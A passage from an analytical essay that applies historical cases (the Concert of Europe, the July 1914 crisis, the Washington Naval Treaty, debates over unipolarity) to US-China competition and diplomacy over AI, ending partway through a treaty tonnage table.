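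Gerhard Schröder, the German chancellor, was heading for defeat in the 2002 election and needed to win back left-wing voters. He refused to support an invasion of Iraq even if the Security Council approved it, which is hard to reconcile with trying to constrain the United States through the United Nations. The Turkish government agreed to let American troops attack from its territory, but the plan also needed parliament's approval. More members voted for it than against it, but nineteen abstained, which left it three votes short under Turkish rules. Russia had a $12 billion oil contract and about $8 billion of Iraqi debt at stake, and it let France and Germany lead the opposition to protect its relations with Washington.

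France is the most doubtful case, because President Jacques Chirac said publicly that he wanted a multipolar world. Brooks and Wohlforth explain his policy by his fear that an occupation of Iraq would feed terrorism, his wish to regain the leadership of the European Union from a position of strength over Schröder, and his standing at home. These are good reasons, but Chirac could have thought the war foolish and also disliked living with a country that was able to start it despite objections.

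Whatever its motives, the opposition had little effect on the invasion, which went ahead on schedule and succeeded without Turkey. Soft balancing, if that is the right name for this opposition, did deny the United States a mandate, and with it troops and money that might have made the occupation easier.

### Is the unipolar period over?

In 2002 Brooks and Wohlforth reported a Chinese intelligence estimate that China would have roughly a third to a half of American capabilities by 2020. They expected no serious challenger for decades, and they still argued in 2023 that the system was unipolar. In *The Long Unipolar Moment?* (2023), an exchange in Foreign Affairs, a critic replies that a challenger does not need the best technology, only enough technology of adequate quality. China had almost no computer industry in the late 1980s and now makes many of the chips that run the world economy,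 so the American lead might not decide a war between the two. Toft's *From Unipolarity to Bipolarity* also treats the unipolar system as having given way to another.

American officials have moved in the same direction. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said in January 2025 that a unipolar world was an anomaly produced by the end of the Cold War, and that the world was returning to several great powers. Segal's description of AI as a contest between two powers fits better with Toft's view.

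Part of this disagreement is about definitions. In 2002 Brooks and Wohlforth complained that their opponents had changed the standard by calling the world multipolar merely because the United States could not solve every problem alone. They asked instead whether any other power could sustain a focused rivalry with the United States. By that standard the unipolar period has probably ended, at least in East Asia, after lasting about as long as Krauthammer expected, though the United States remains the only country that can fight a large war far from home.

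### What primacy did not cause

The long peace among the major powers began well before 1991, so primacy cannot fully explain it. Nuclear weapons are the obvious alternative explanation. Every government the United States attacked between 1991 and 2003 lacked them, and it did not attack North Korea after 2003. Monteiro's *Theory of Unipolar Politics* argues that nuclear weapons help American preponderance last but leave frequent conflict likely. A country with a secure nuclear arsenal can tolerate a much stronger country and has less reason to ruin itself trying to match it.

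But nuclear weapons did not keep the peace by themselves. In May 1999 India and Pakistan, which had both tested nuclear weapons the year before, fought over the Kargil district of Kashmir. The war ended after President Clinton demanded that Pakistan withdraw, so American influence plausibly ended a war that nuclear weapons had failed to prevent.

Democracy may explain why the United States, Western Europe and Japan did not fight one another, since established democracies very rarely do. It can't explain peace with China. It also doesn't easily explain why the United States went to war so often, because according to several theories democracies settle disputes more easily and fight shorter wars. Trade gave China and the United States a great deal to lose from a conflict, especially after China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001. But Russia also had a great deal to lose, and its gas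 sales to Europe did not stop it from invading Ukraine.

Primacy is left to explain only the fall in major powers' defence spending in the late 1990s, some of the calm among American allies, and the exposed position of states such as Iraq. Even these effects depended on nuclear weapons, because Russia and China could tolerate American dominance knowing that nobody would invade them. Monteiro notes that his theory would no longer apply if the United States could destroy every other country's nuclear forces in a first strike. People who expect AI to provide a decisive strategic advantage expect something very similar. Russia and China would then have the same reasons to resist that Iraq and North Korea had, and they would be able to use their nuclear weapons until they lost them.

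## How the Concert of Europe managed crises among great powers

Great powers can keep order among themselves without one dominant state. From the end of 1815 until 1854, Britain, Russia, Austria, Prussia and France avoided war with one another, after fighting for most of the previous 25 years. The arrangement behind this peace, which historians call the Concert of Europe, had no headquarters or permanent staff. It served the great powers well, but everyone else often fared badly under it.

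### The settlement and its rules

The states that defeated Napoleon redrew the map of Europe at the Congress of Vienna in 1814 and 1815. They had good reason to fear France, but the Duke of Wellington warned that if they took too much from it, peace would last only until France saw a chance to win back what it had lost. The victors left France roughly the size it had been before its conquests and surrounded it with stronger neighbours, including a new Kingdom of the Netherlands that united Belgium and Holland.

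The victors also needed France. Russia had taken most of Poland, and Prussia wanted Saxony. So in January 1815 Britain and Austria signed a secret treaty with France to stop Prussia. Nine days later France had a seat on the council that made the main decisions. Allied troops left France in 1818 and it became a full partner, though the other four powers privately renewed their alliance against it.

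The Quadruple Alliance, signed in November 1815, provided for periodic meetings on the powers' common interests. The powers held four congresses between 1818 and 1822, and afterwards called conferences when a crisis required one. Jervis explains in *From Balance to Concert* that the powers did not accept a change to the settlement as legitimate until they had all agreed to it, which made it harder for any of them to profit alone. But the British foreign secretary George Canning thought conferences "useless if we are in agreement, dangerous if we are not."

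The powers also promised in writing not to exploit a crisis. When Britain, Russia and France agreed in 1827 to intervene in the Greek revolt against Ottoman rule, each gave up any claim to territory, exclusive influence or special trading rights. Jervis admits that they repeated such promises so often that the words may have become a ritual.

No treaty required all five great powers to act against a state that broke the rules. A British memorandum of 1818 said that injured states would enforce the rules themselves if they chose to defend their rights. Slantchev (2005), in *Territory and Commitment*, considers this a strength. The powers had drawn the borders so that almost any change would hurt some group of states strong enough to prevent it. A threat from a state with its own interests at stake was also easier to believe than a general promise to defend the peace.

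The great powers usually gave a defeated rival a way back. In 1840 France supported the ruler of Egypt against the Ottoman Sultan, and the other four powers signed a convention against Egypt without France. France mobilised nearly half a million men, but King Louis-Philippe refused to fight and replaced his prime minister. Austria and Prussia helped France retreat with some dignity, and by July 1841 France was signing agreements with the other powers again.

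### Belgium, 1830 to 1839

The Belgians revolted against the Dutch king, William I, in August 1830 and declared independence in October. Three great powers had reasons to send troops. Tsar Nicholas I of Russia thought the rebels were robbing a fellow monarch and mobilised an army. Prussia also sided with William. France had just had its own revolution, and many French people sympathised with the Belgians or wanted to annex them. Britain wanted to keep all three out, especially France.

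France warned that it would resist a Prussian intervention. Prussia believed the warning and would not fight without allies. It also refused to let Russian troops cross its territory, their only practical route. A rising in Warsaw at the end of November then gave the Tsar's army a more urgent task.

By then the five powers had begun a conference in London. In December they accepted that the union of Belgium and Holland had failed. In January 1831 they set terms for separating the two countries and promised to seek no territory, exclusive influence or "isolated advantages" in Belgium. They also decided that Belgium would be permanently neutral, so it could still serve as a barrier to France. Louis-Philippe declined the Belgian crown on behalf of his second son because he needed the other powers to accept his own new government. Leopold of Saxe-Coburg, a German prince with close ties to Britain,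 took the throne in July.

The Dutch invaded Belgium in August 1831. A French army marched in to drive them out, and France said there had been no time to consult the other powers. The settlement was meant to keep France out of Belgium, but France had the army best placed to defend the country. The other powers approved the intervention on condition that the French left afterwards. France tried to get a small piece of territory, gave up when Britain objected, and settled for the demolition of several border forts.

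In late 1832, with Dutch troops still holding the citadel at Antwerp, the British navy blockaded Dutch ports and a French army besieged the citadel. The French withdrew three days after the garrison surrendered. The Dutch king, William I, refused to accept the settlement until 1838. In 1839 all five powers guaranteed Belgium's independence and neutrality, and no great power violated that guarantee until Germany invaded in August 1914.

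French troops had entered Belgium twice and withdrawn both times. France showed this restraint largely because it feared a wider war, expecting any annexation to unite Europe against it. The written promise also helped, because it gave every government the same way to judge French intentions. If French soldiers had stayed after the Dutch retreated, every government would have known within days that France had broken its word.

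### Who paid for the peace

The Belgians gained a state partly because the great powers could fit one into their settlement, but liberals in Naples and Spain lost their constitutions to foreign intervention. Revolts in 1820 had forced the kings of both countries to accept those constitutions. Austria, Russia and Prussia met at Troppau and claimed a right to intervene wherever a revolution threatened the European order. An Austrian army restored the king of Naples to absolute power in 1821, and a French army restored the king of Spain to absolute power in 1823, after a congress at Verona had supported intervention. The Spanish king then persecuted the liberals. Britain objected to a general right of intervention, but not to Austria's action in Naples, which it regarded as within Austria's sphere of influence.

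The powers had treated small states as bargaining material from the start. They kept only 38 of the more than 350 German states that had existed before Napoleon. At Vienna a Statistical Committee counted the inhabitants of disputed territories so that the powers could compensate one another with the right number of people, but it did not ask which government those people wanted. The king of Saxony lost about half his kingdom, and the great powers' envoys told him they had come for his consent, not his opinion.

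Repression eventually weakened the Concert. Schroeder, in *International politics, peace, and war, 1815-1914*, distinguishes the adaptable rules for relations between states from the Austrian chancellor Metternich's programme of suppressing reform within them. Metternich used the treaties of 1815 to justify his programme, so his opponents came to hate the treaties as well as the programme. He also stopped the German, Italian and Polish arrangements from developing. The powers could still manage crises in those places but could do little about the causes.

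### Why the great powers held back

Jervis argues that the war against Napoleon changed what each state stood to gain and lose. The victors now knew how destructive a general war was, and feared that another would bring revolution. They expected France to exploit any quarrel among them. A state that cheated one partner could also expect trouble from the others.

A standard result about repeated games shows why such changes matter. Suppose that two states cooperate until one of them cheats, after which neither cooperates again. Let R be what each gets per round from cooperation, T what a state gets in the round when it cheats, and P what each gets per round once cooperation has collapsed. If δ is again the weight on the next round's payoff, as in Bas and Coe's model of preventive war, cooperation is worthwhile when

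δ > (T − R) ÷ (T − P)

With invented payoffs of R = 3, T = 5 and P = 1, δ must be above 0.5. If a great war made the collapse of cooperation much more frightening, P might fall to −4, and the prospect of third parties stepping in might lower T to 4. The threshold would then drop to one-eighth, and even fairly short-sighted governments would cooperate.

The historian W. N. Medlicott doubted that the Concert kept the peace, writing that "it was peace that maintained the Concert". On this view, exhausted governments did not want to fight, and their conferences reflected that mood. Schroeder (1986), in *The 19th-Century International System*, replies that earlier wars had been almost as exhausting, and the Thirty Years' War probably more so, without producing similar results. Exhaustion is an even weaker explanation for the great powers' restraint from 1848 to 1850, a generation after Napoleon.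 Revolutions broke out across the continent and local wars began in northern Italy and Schleswig-Holstein, but no two great powers fought each other and no international border moved.

Schroeder's own explanation is that governments had learned from Napoleon's wars that expansion would not make them safe. They still competed, but for influence rather than one another's territory. When one broke the accepted rules, the others usually jointly pressured it through the Concert instead of arming against it.

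British and Russian dominance is harder to dismiss as an explanation for the peace. In 1816 Russia had about 800,000 soldiers, more than the other four powers combined, though many were poorly prepared. Britain had 255,000 and command of the sea, Austria 220,000, France 132,000 and Prussia 130,000. Schroeder agrees that Britain and Russia could settle most matters when they worked together. Slantchev thinks self-interest is enough to explain the peace, because the settlement gave the two strongest powers most of what they wanted and meant that France or Prussia would lose more than it gained by overturning it.

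Russia sometimes took less than it could have. *Defensive realism and the Concert of Europe* (Rendall, 2006) examines four crises between 1814 and 1840 and finds that the balance of power restrained Russia, Prussia and France, but that all three also restrained themselves. Russia could have toppled the Ottoman Empire after defeating it in 1829, and chose not to. Slantchev accepts that no opposing coalition was about to form, but thinks Russia held back because it did not want to wreck a European system that suited it. He and Schroeder therefore largely agree on what Russia did, and differ mainly on whether it had learned restraint or was simply content. One way to test the two explanations is to look at what Russia did once it was no longer content.

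### From 1848 to the Crimean War

The revolutions of 1848 left the borders intact but drove out Metternich and Louis-Philippe. Louis Napoleon, who became president of France that December and emperor in 1852, wanted to undo the settlement that had followed his uncle's defeat. Other new leaders were as conservative as Metternich but hoped to win popular support with a strong army and an active foreign policy.

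The breakdown began in the Ottoman Empire, which the Vienna settlement had not covered. In 1853 a dispute over the rights of Christians there led Nicholas to occupy the Danubian Principalities, in what is now Romania. The other four powers drafted a compromise. Russia accepted it, but the Ottoman government demanded changes, and Britain and France did little to make the Ottomans back down. The Ottomans declared war on Russia in October, and Britain and France joined them the following March.

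Nicholas may have relied too much on the Concert. He had helped Austria crush a Hungarian revolt in 1849 and probably expected its support in return, but Austria forced him to leave the Principalities. Jervis describes this mistake more generally. A strong concert can tempt its members to abuse it, because a government that thinks its partners have no choice but to cooperate will take liberties.

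The peace of 1856 barred Russia from keeping a war fleet on the Black Sea, the kind of humiliation the victors had avoided imposing on France in 1815. Russia began working with France to overturn the settlement it had once protected. Slantchev compares two crises over Schleswig. In 1848 Russia, with British and French support, made Prussia stop its war against Denmark. In 1864 Russia stood aside, and Prussia and Austria took the duchy. The contrast is good evidence that the Concert had depended on a satisfied Russia.

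Schroeder points out that the habits of the Concert did not disappear at once. Britain and France tried hard to draw Austria and Prussia into the Crimean War and failed. Otto von Bismarck needed four years as Prussia's leader to manoeuvre Austria into a war on terms that suited him. Still, the great powers fought five wars with one another between 1854 and 1871, so those habits only slowed states that wanted to fight.

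### A concert for a dangerous technology

The Concert managed disputes over territory, and no power could annex a country like Belgium in secret. A government might train a powerful AI model without its rivals knowing what the model could do, so a promise not to seek advantage would mean little unless its rivals could verify it. Territory was also easy to trade. Prussia gave up part of its claim to Saxony and took land on the Rhine instead. Governments could divide computer chips in a similar way, but the side with better software would get more out of the same chips.

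The payoff from cheating might also be much larger. Raising it to 50 in the earlier example, with R at 3 and P at 1, lifts the threshold to 47/49, or about 0.96. If cheating gave one side a decisive strategic advantage, there would be no later round in which to punish it, and this kind of cooperation would fail altogether.

Jervis's history is also discouraging, because he finds concerts only after major wars against a would-be hegemon, in 1815, 1919 and 1945, and the last two barely existed. Three cases are too few to establish a law, but the United States and China have had no comparable unifying experience recently. Jervis also thinks a concert needs more than two major powers, so that others can help a member whose partner has cheated it. The monarchs of 1815 feared revolution more than they feared one another, and the American and Chinese governments also have a shared reason to fear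 AI agents that nobody controls and terrorists who use AI to make weapons.

Most proposals for new concerts concern diplomacy in general. In 2021 Richard Haass and Charles Kupchan proposed a standing forum of China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States that would consult but not make binding decisions. Rynning, writing after Russia seized Crimea, thought it more urgent to rescue the concert among Western states. A broad forum would give a member more potential helpers if another member cheated, but it would also include governments with no frontier AI to restrain.

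### The American-Chinese dialogue

When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called the talks the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes China's foreign ministry as saying that it respected the American wording, but the statement did not adopt it. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that the White House text did not specify when the channel would open, which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to disclose.

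Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States and China would first need domestic rules requiring companies to report serious AI incidents, and would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He expects one likely trigger to be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Agents have already done this in a safety exercise in July, when nearly 700 of them, built on OpenAI's models, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

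On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* adds that he had suggested discussing uncontrollable agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, they promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported an agreement on "minimum guardrails", but this claim needs better confirmation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that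 Trump told the wider Asia-Pacific summit he opposed global regulation of AI.

The dialogue clearly shares the Concert's practice of regular meetings. Trump and Xi had met three times in 2026 by then and expected to meet again in Miami in December. The incident channel could also provide the kind of early warning that helped European governments avoid misreading one another. The dialogue also involves some concern for the other side's dignity. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* quotes Trump as saying before the trip, "I do not think you want to insult China just before you get there."

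But the two countries have not promised to forgo unilateral gains, and they are openly seeking them. On 16 November the United States announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in overseas data centres. It requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and it took effect on the day the leaders met. China threatened countermeasures. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks the September agreement may be close to the most the two countries can manage, because the United States is ahead and China believes it can catch up. Neither country is satisfied with its position in AI, whereas the strongest powers in 1815 were largely satisfied with what they had.

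The five countries on the licence list had no seat at the September or November talks. China says it wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI. That would give such countries a voice, but it would also give China a forum where the United States has fewer advantages.

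## How the balance of power failed in July 1914

In the summer of 1914, six great powers shared Europe and none could dominate the rest. They had formed two groups. Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy made up the Triple Alliance. France and Russia were allied against Germany, and Britain had friendly understandings with both but no treaty obligation to fight for either. These powers had avoided war with one another since 1871. Within six weeks of Archduke Franz Ferdinand's murder in Sarajevo, five of the six were at war. Most of their leaders saw the danger but went ahead because they thought backing down would be worse.

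### From Sarajevo to London

On 28 June Gavrilo Princip, a Bosnian Serb, shot Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne. Officers in Serbian military intelligence had helped arm his group. Austria-Hungary wanted to punish Serbia but could not risk facing Russia, Serbia's protector, alone. On 5 and 6 July Kaiser Wilhelm II and his chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, promised Austria-Hungary German support whatever it decided. This promise, known as the "blank cheque", removed the main restraint on Vienna.

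Austria-Hungary then waited more than two weeks. The Hungarian prime minister opposed war until the middle of July, many soldiers were on harvest leave, and ministers wanted the French president, Raymond Poincaré, to finish a visit to Russia first. During the delay, Austria-Hungary lost much of the sympathy that might have let it fight a quick local war. On 23 July it sent Serbia an ultimatum with a 48-hour limit, written so that Serbia would refuse. Serbia accepted most of the demands but would not let Austro-Hungarian officials take part in an inquiry on its soil, and Austria-Hungary broke off relations on 25 July.

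The next day Sir Edward Grey, the British foreign secretary, proposed a conference of Britain, France, Germany and Italy. Germany declined, which ruled out the method the Concert had used over Belgium. On 28 July Wilhelm read the Serbian reply and decided that it removed every reason for war. He suggested that Austria-Hungary occupy Belgrade as security and then negotiate. Bethmann passed this on late and in a weaker form. Austria-Hungary declared war that same day, so any settlement would now have to stop a war that had already begun.

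On 29 July Tsar Nicholas II approved general mobilisation, then cancelled it that evening after a telegram from Wilhelm and called up only the forces facing Austria-Hungary. His generals objected that a partial mobilisation would disrupt a general one later. Early on 30 July Bethmann at last urged Vienna to accept mediation, but that afternoon the Tsar gave in to his generals and ordered general mobilisation, which ended Bethmann's efforts. On 31 July Germany gave Russia twelve hours to stop mobilising. It declared war on Russia on 1 August and on France on 3 August.

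Britain could still have stayed out of the war. On 2 August its cabinet promised to protect the French coast from the German fleet, and that evening Germany demanded passage through Belgium. Belgium refused, and German troops invaded on 4 August, breaking the 1839 guarantee of Belgian neutrality. Britain declared war that night.

### Did the alliances drag anyone in?

A state in a multipolar system may depend heavily on its allies because it can't face several rivals alone. Christensen and Snyder (1990), in *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks*, describe two opposite mistakes that can follow. In chain-ganging, a state follows a reckless ally into war because its own security depends on the ally's survival. In buck-passing, it leaves others to resist an aggressor. They argue that the choice depends on whether leaders expect attackers or defenders to have the advantage. If leaders expect an attacker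 to crush their ally within weeks, they have to join at once, as they did in 1914. If they expect the ally to hold out, they can wait, as several governments did when Hitler threatened Europe in the 1930s.

Germany had only one reliable ally among the great powers, Austria-Hungary, and feared that it would decline further if Serbia went unpunished. Germany was still a willing partner, encouraging Vienna to act and declaring war on Russia five days before Austria-Hungary did. France was also a willing partner to Russia. In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg writes that when Poincaré heard Russia would advise the Serbs not to resist an Austrian invasion, he called it an "abdication." Italy decided that its treaty did not cover a war its allies had started, and stayed neutral.

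Dominic Tierney argued in *Does Chain-Ganging Cause The Outbreak Of War?* (2011) that alliances did not cause the outbreak of war in 1914. Christensen and Snyder replied in *Multipolarity, Perceptions, and the Tragedy of 1914* that they had only tried to explain why European wars spread across the continent. That narrower claim holds up well. Alliances help explain how a quarrel over Serbia led to fighting in Belgium, but Austria-Hungary and Germany still chose to press the quarrel.

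### The cult of the offensive

Van Evera (1984), in *The Cult of the Offensive*, traced much of the danger to a mistaken belief that attackers had a large advantage. Germany planned to defeat France in about six weeks, France planned to attack into Lorraine, and Russia planned to invade East Prussia. If conquest is easy, even a small shift in strength can threaten a state's survival, and a government that waits for its rival to move may lose the war. Governments therefore react faster to threats and, Van Evera adds, keep their plans more secret, because an enemy can gain more from learning them. Even Bethmann apparently did not learn until the end of July that the German plan required an attack on the Belgian fortress of Liège within days of mobilisation.

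All three offensives had failed by the middle of September 1914, and the western front then barely moved for more than three years. The generals had badly overestimated what an attack could achieve.

Scott Sagan replied in *1914 Revisited* (1986) that the generals also had a good political reason to plan attacks, which was to protect their allies. If Germany threw most of its army at France, a Russian army that stayed behind its own border would be little help. If Sagan is right, convincing generals that defenders would win would not have been enough to fix the problem, because a purely defensive army might have left an exposed ally to be conquered.

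James Fearon's *The Offense-Defense Balance and War Since 1648* calls the evidence that offensive advantages cause war "decidedly mixed." But Van Evera's claim about 1914 concerns what leaders believed, which can be very different from what their weapons allowed.

### War by timetable

To mobilise, an army recalled its reservists and sent them to the frontier by rail, on a schedule its staff had prepared years earlier. The Russian and French armies could then wait there while diplomats talked, but the German army could not, because its plan depended on beating France before Russia's slower forces were ready. Each day of Russian preparation left Germany less time to do this.

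The political scientist Jack Levy concluded that war was already likely when the archduke died, given the alliances, the leaders' interests and their problems at home. Leaders still had some choices, but these narrowed as the crisis went on.

By 1 August, the German plan gave the country's leaders very few options. That evening, a telegram from London seemed to promise that France would stay neutral if Germany fought only Russia. Wilhelm told Helmuth von Moltke, chief of the general staff, to send the whole army east. Moltke answered that this was impossible because the staff had stopped preparing an eastern deployment the year before. London soon cleared up the misunderstanding, so nobody found out whether Wilhelm would have insisted.

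Trachtenberg finds little evidence of a serious attempt at peace, so he doubts that military preparations stopped one. Russia and France barely considered terms that would punish Serbia while leaving it independent, and Austria-Hungary and Germany wanted at least a local war. He adds that governments often make concessions only when war looks close, so leaders could not finish negotiating before they began making threats.

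They also gave up military speed for political reasons. 1914-1918-online's *The Historiography of the Origins of the First World War* points out that Poincaré kept French troops ten kilometres behind the border so that no accidental clash could make France look like the aggressor. Russia's mobilisation likewise helped German leaders persuade socialists and trade unions that the war was defensive. The timetables made the last days more dangerous, but civilians still made the decisions.

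### Fear of Russia and hope of British neutrality

Russia was enlarging its army under a programme due to finish in 1917, and French loans were paying for railways towards the German border. According to the German foreign secretary's later account, Moltke told him in the spring of 1914 that Germany should fight before Russia was ready. Van Evera records that Bethmann saw little point in planting trees on his estate near Berlin, since "in a few years the Russians would be here anyway."

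Bas and Coe later formalized this motive for preventive war. Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg, thinks it governed German policy. He argues that Germany preferred a continental war to a local victory over Serbia because it might never get a better chance. Stephen Schuker, the other respondent, objects that Germany had no intelligence showing that a stronger Russia would become hostile. Jervis, who introduced the exchange, finds the German fear reasonable but thinks better policies might have dealt with it.

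Trachtenberg argues that France and Russia reasoned similarly. On 6 August Poincaré worried that Germany might accept American mediation, which would leave France to face an undefeated Germany later. Copeland answers that France and Russia would have preferred peace in July but prepared to fight because they expected a German attack within days. Poincaré's remark came three days after Germany declared war on France, which favours Copeland's view.

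Bethmann also hoped that Britain would stay out. Most of the British cabinet opposed intervention, so Grey could not promise to fight. On 29 July he privately warned the German ambassador that Britain could not stand aside for long if France entered the war. The warning reached Berlin that night, and within hours Bethmann was urging Vienna to negotiate. The timing is the best evidence that an earlier warning might have changed German policy.

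Some invented numbers show how fear of Russia made this hope more dangerous. Suppose that German leaders value a war without Britain at 6, a war against Britain at −6 and backing down at 0. If q is the chance that Britain stays neutral, they should risk war when

6q − 6(1 − q) > 0, or q > 1/2

If they expect to be much weaker than Russia in a few years, backing down might be worth −4 instead. They should then risk war when

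6q − 6(1 − q) > −4, or q > 1/6

A British warning that cut the chance of neutrality from 60 to 30 per cent would have prevented war in the first case but not in the second.

Moltke expected Britain's small army to make little difference, so a warning would have worried him less than it worried Bethmann. If Copeland is right that Germany wanted a continental war, even a very clear warning might only have postponed it. Grey also had to consider that a firm promise to support France and Russia could have made them less willing to compromise.

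### Was multipolarity at fault?

The same six powers had recently handled two similar crises. In October 1912 four Balkan states attacked the Ottoman Empire, and Serbian troops soon reached the Adriatic, which Austria-Hungary was determined to make them leave. Austria-Hungary and Russia kept extra soldiers in service. From December the powers' ambassadors met in London under Grey and agreed to create an independent Albania, which cut Serbia off from the sea. In October 1913 Austria-Hungary gave Serbia eight days to withdraw from Albanian territory, and Serbia complied. The number of great powers and the main alliances were the same as in July 1914, so multipolarity alone cannot explain the war.

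Leaders chose differently in July 1914 than in the earlier crises, and some of them had been replaced. In November 1912 the Russian war minister, Vladimir Sukhomlinov, wanted to take military measures against Austria-Hungary. The prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, objected that they might cause a war for which Russia was unprepared, and the Tsar dropped the plan. By July 1914 the Tsar had dismissed Kokovtsov, and most Russian leaders felt that they could not give way over Serbia again. Austria-Hungary had learned in 1913 that Serbia yielded to ultimatums. Germany, which had worked with Britain in the earlier crises, refused to do so until it was too late.

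Multipolarity probably did more to make the war large than to start it. Wayman's *Bipolarity and War* separates the distribution of power among states from the way they group into alliances. In data on the major powers from 1816 to 1965, he found that wars tended to be smaller when two states held most of the power, but more likely when the major powers had divided into two alliance blocs. In 1914, Europe's power was spread among several states and most of them were in two blocs, which was the worse condition on both measures. These correlations fit what happened in 1914, but they rest on too few major-power wars to prove much.

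### An accident, a gamble or a plan

The common description of 1914 as a war that nobody wanted conflates three claims. A war is accidental if leaders lose control of events and a mistake or military routine starts the fighting. It is a gamble if they knowingly risk war but misjudge how likely or damaging it will be. It is sought if they want a war and arrange for it to happen.

The claim that the war was accidental has the least support. Herwig (2011), in *"Military Doomsday Machine"?*, finds that decision makers in each country recognised the hazards and that small groups in each capital chose war deliberately. No general began the war without permission, and Nicholas showed on 29 July that a ruler could halt a mobilisation.

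The German historian Fritz Fischer argued in the 1960s that Germany had wanted the war. Germany's rejection of the London conference and Bethmann's handling of Wilhelm's proposal for Belgrade support his argument. Bethmann's appeal to Vienna on 30 July counts against it, unless Bethmann only wanted to make Russia look guilty, as Fischer believed. Jarausch (2012), in *The Illusion of Limited War*, instead describes Bethmann's policy as a calculated risk, in which he hoped to break up the opposing alliance without a great war but was prepared to fight one.

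The evidence best fits the view that Bethmann was gambling, while Moltke came much closer to wanting the war and could see the same decision as an opportunity. The distinction matters for prevention because a hotline can help avoid an accident but does little to stop a government that has decided its chances will only get worse.

### 1914 in writing about AI

In *AI: Experts, Experts Everywhere, But Who Knows What To Think?*, the newsletter writer robertsdavidn compares mobilisation to a software program, arguing that the generals wrote the plans and that once Russia had mobilised, Germany was "a prisoner of its plans." The comparison depends on the idea that leaders lost control to their timetables, which is one of the weaker explanations of 1914. Tsar Nicholas II stopped his own mobilisation for a day, and Germany's leaders had helped to create the crisis they claimed to be trapped in.

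The warning may still be right about AI. An interview by the podcaster Luisa Rodriguez raises the possibility, without citing 1914, that fighting between autonomous weapons could become too fast for humans to control or stop. Nicholas had an evening to reconsider his order, but a commander might have only seconds to overrule an automated counterattack. This danger would arise only if governments let machines counterattack without human approval, which they can still refuse to do.

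In a 2023 interview with The Economist, Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state and co-author of a book on AI, likened US-China relations to the years before the First World War because neither side had much room for political concessions. His comparison depends on the narrowing of choices that Levy described, and it could apply even if humans made every decision slowly.

Germany's fear of Russia was a different mechanism, and it is the precedent for the fear that a country losing an AI race might attack before its rival gains a permanent lead. Hendrycks and co-authors use similar reasoning when they expect states to sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. Keeping humans in control would not remove this danger, because Moltke recommended war deliberately.

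Moltke also thought he knew roughly when his chance would disappear, because Russia's programme was due to finish in 1917. A government watching a rival's AI laboratories would have to guess when they might produce something decisive. Given that uncertainty, it could wait for better evidence or act early out of fear. If both countries had nuclear weapons, the attacker would also risk destruction on a scale that Germany did not face in 1914. Fear of decline would therefore have to be much stronger to cause open war, though it might easily be enough to cause sabotage.

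## How the Washington Naval Treaty limited rival fleets, and why it ended

Germany's fear of a stronger Russia in 1914 suggests one remedy, which is for rivals to agree in advance how strong each will be. The United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy tried this with battleships in a treaty signed in Washington on 6 February 1922. It largely stopped the battleship race for fourteen years, though some of the competition moved into cruisers, submarines and aircraft carriers. The treaty lapsed at the end of 1936 because Japan would no longer accept a smaller fleet than the American or British one.

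### Why five powers accepted limits

Soon after the First World War, the winners were competing to build warships. President Woodrow Wilson wanted the United States to have "incomparably the greatest navy in the world". He had begun a programme of capital ships (battleships and the faster battlecruisers) in 1916, and he continued it after the war. Japan planned eight new battleships and eight battlecruisers in response. British admirals wanted to match the American ships.

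The naval race was expensive. According to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*, Japan's naval budget rose from about ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million in 1921, when it took almost a third of national spending. That year the Japanese economy shrank by more than 8 per cent and the British economy by 9.7 per cent. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, hated the idea of American naval supremacy but feared a contest against "the greatest resources in the world".

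The United States could best afford a naval arms race. President Warren Harding privately told a journalist that if the other powers refused to settle, his country would go ahead and build. But Congress had voted overwhelmingly for a conference to cut naval spending, so he was less free to build than he implied. Britain and Japan were therefore negotiating partly to stop American ships that Congress might never have paid for.

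Britain's 1902 alliance with Japan was another obstacle. The powers eventually chose a 5:5:3 ratio of naval strength for the United States, Britain and Japan. With the alliance still in force, American planners would have had to count that as five against eight. The Four-Power Treaty of December 1921, in which Britain, Japan, France and the United States promised to respect one another's Pacific islands, in effect replaced the alliance. France and Italy could not afford a naval race with the three larger powers, and Italy gained formal equality with France.

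### The terms

Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened the conference on 12 November 1921 by naming the ships he wanted to stop building or scrap, including thirty American ones, half of them still under construction. He based the ratio on each navy's existing strength. Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, explains that Hughes expected endless escalation if each government argued from its own needs.

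The treaty text, published in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), gives these limits in tons. The French and Italian figures for the ships initially kept are in metric tons, which are slightly lighter.

| Power | Capital ships kept at first | Their tonnage | Eventual limit | Aircraft carrier limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18 | 500,650 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
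| British Empire | 22 | 580,450 | 525,000 | 135,000 |
| Japan | 10 | 301,320 | 315,000 | 81,000 |
| France | 10 | 221,170 | 175,000 | 60,000 |
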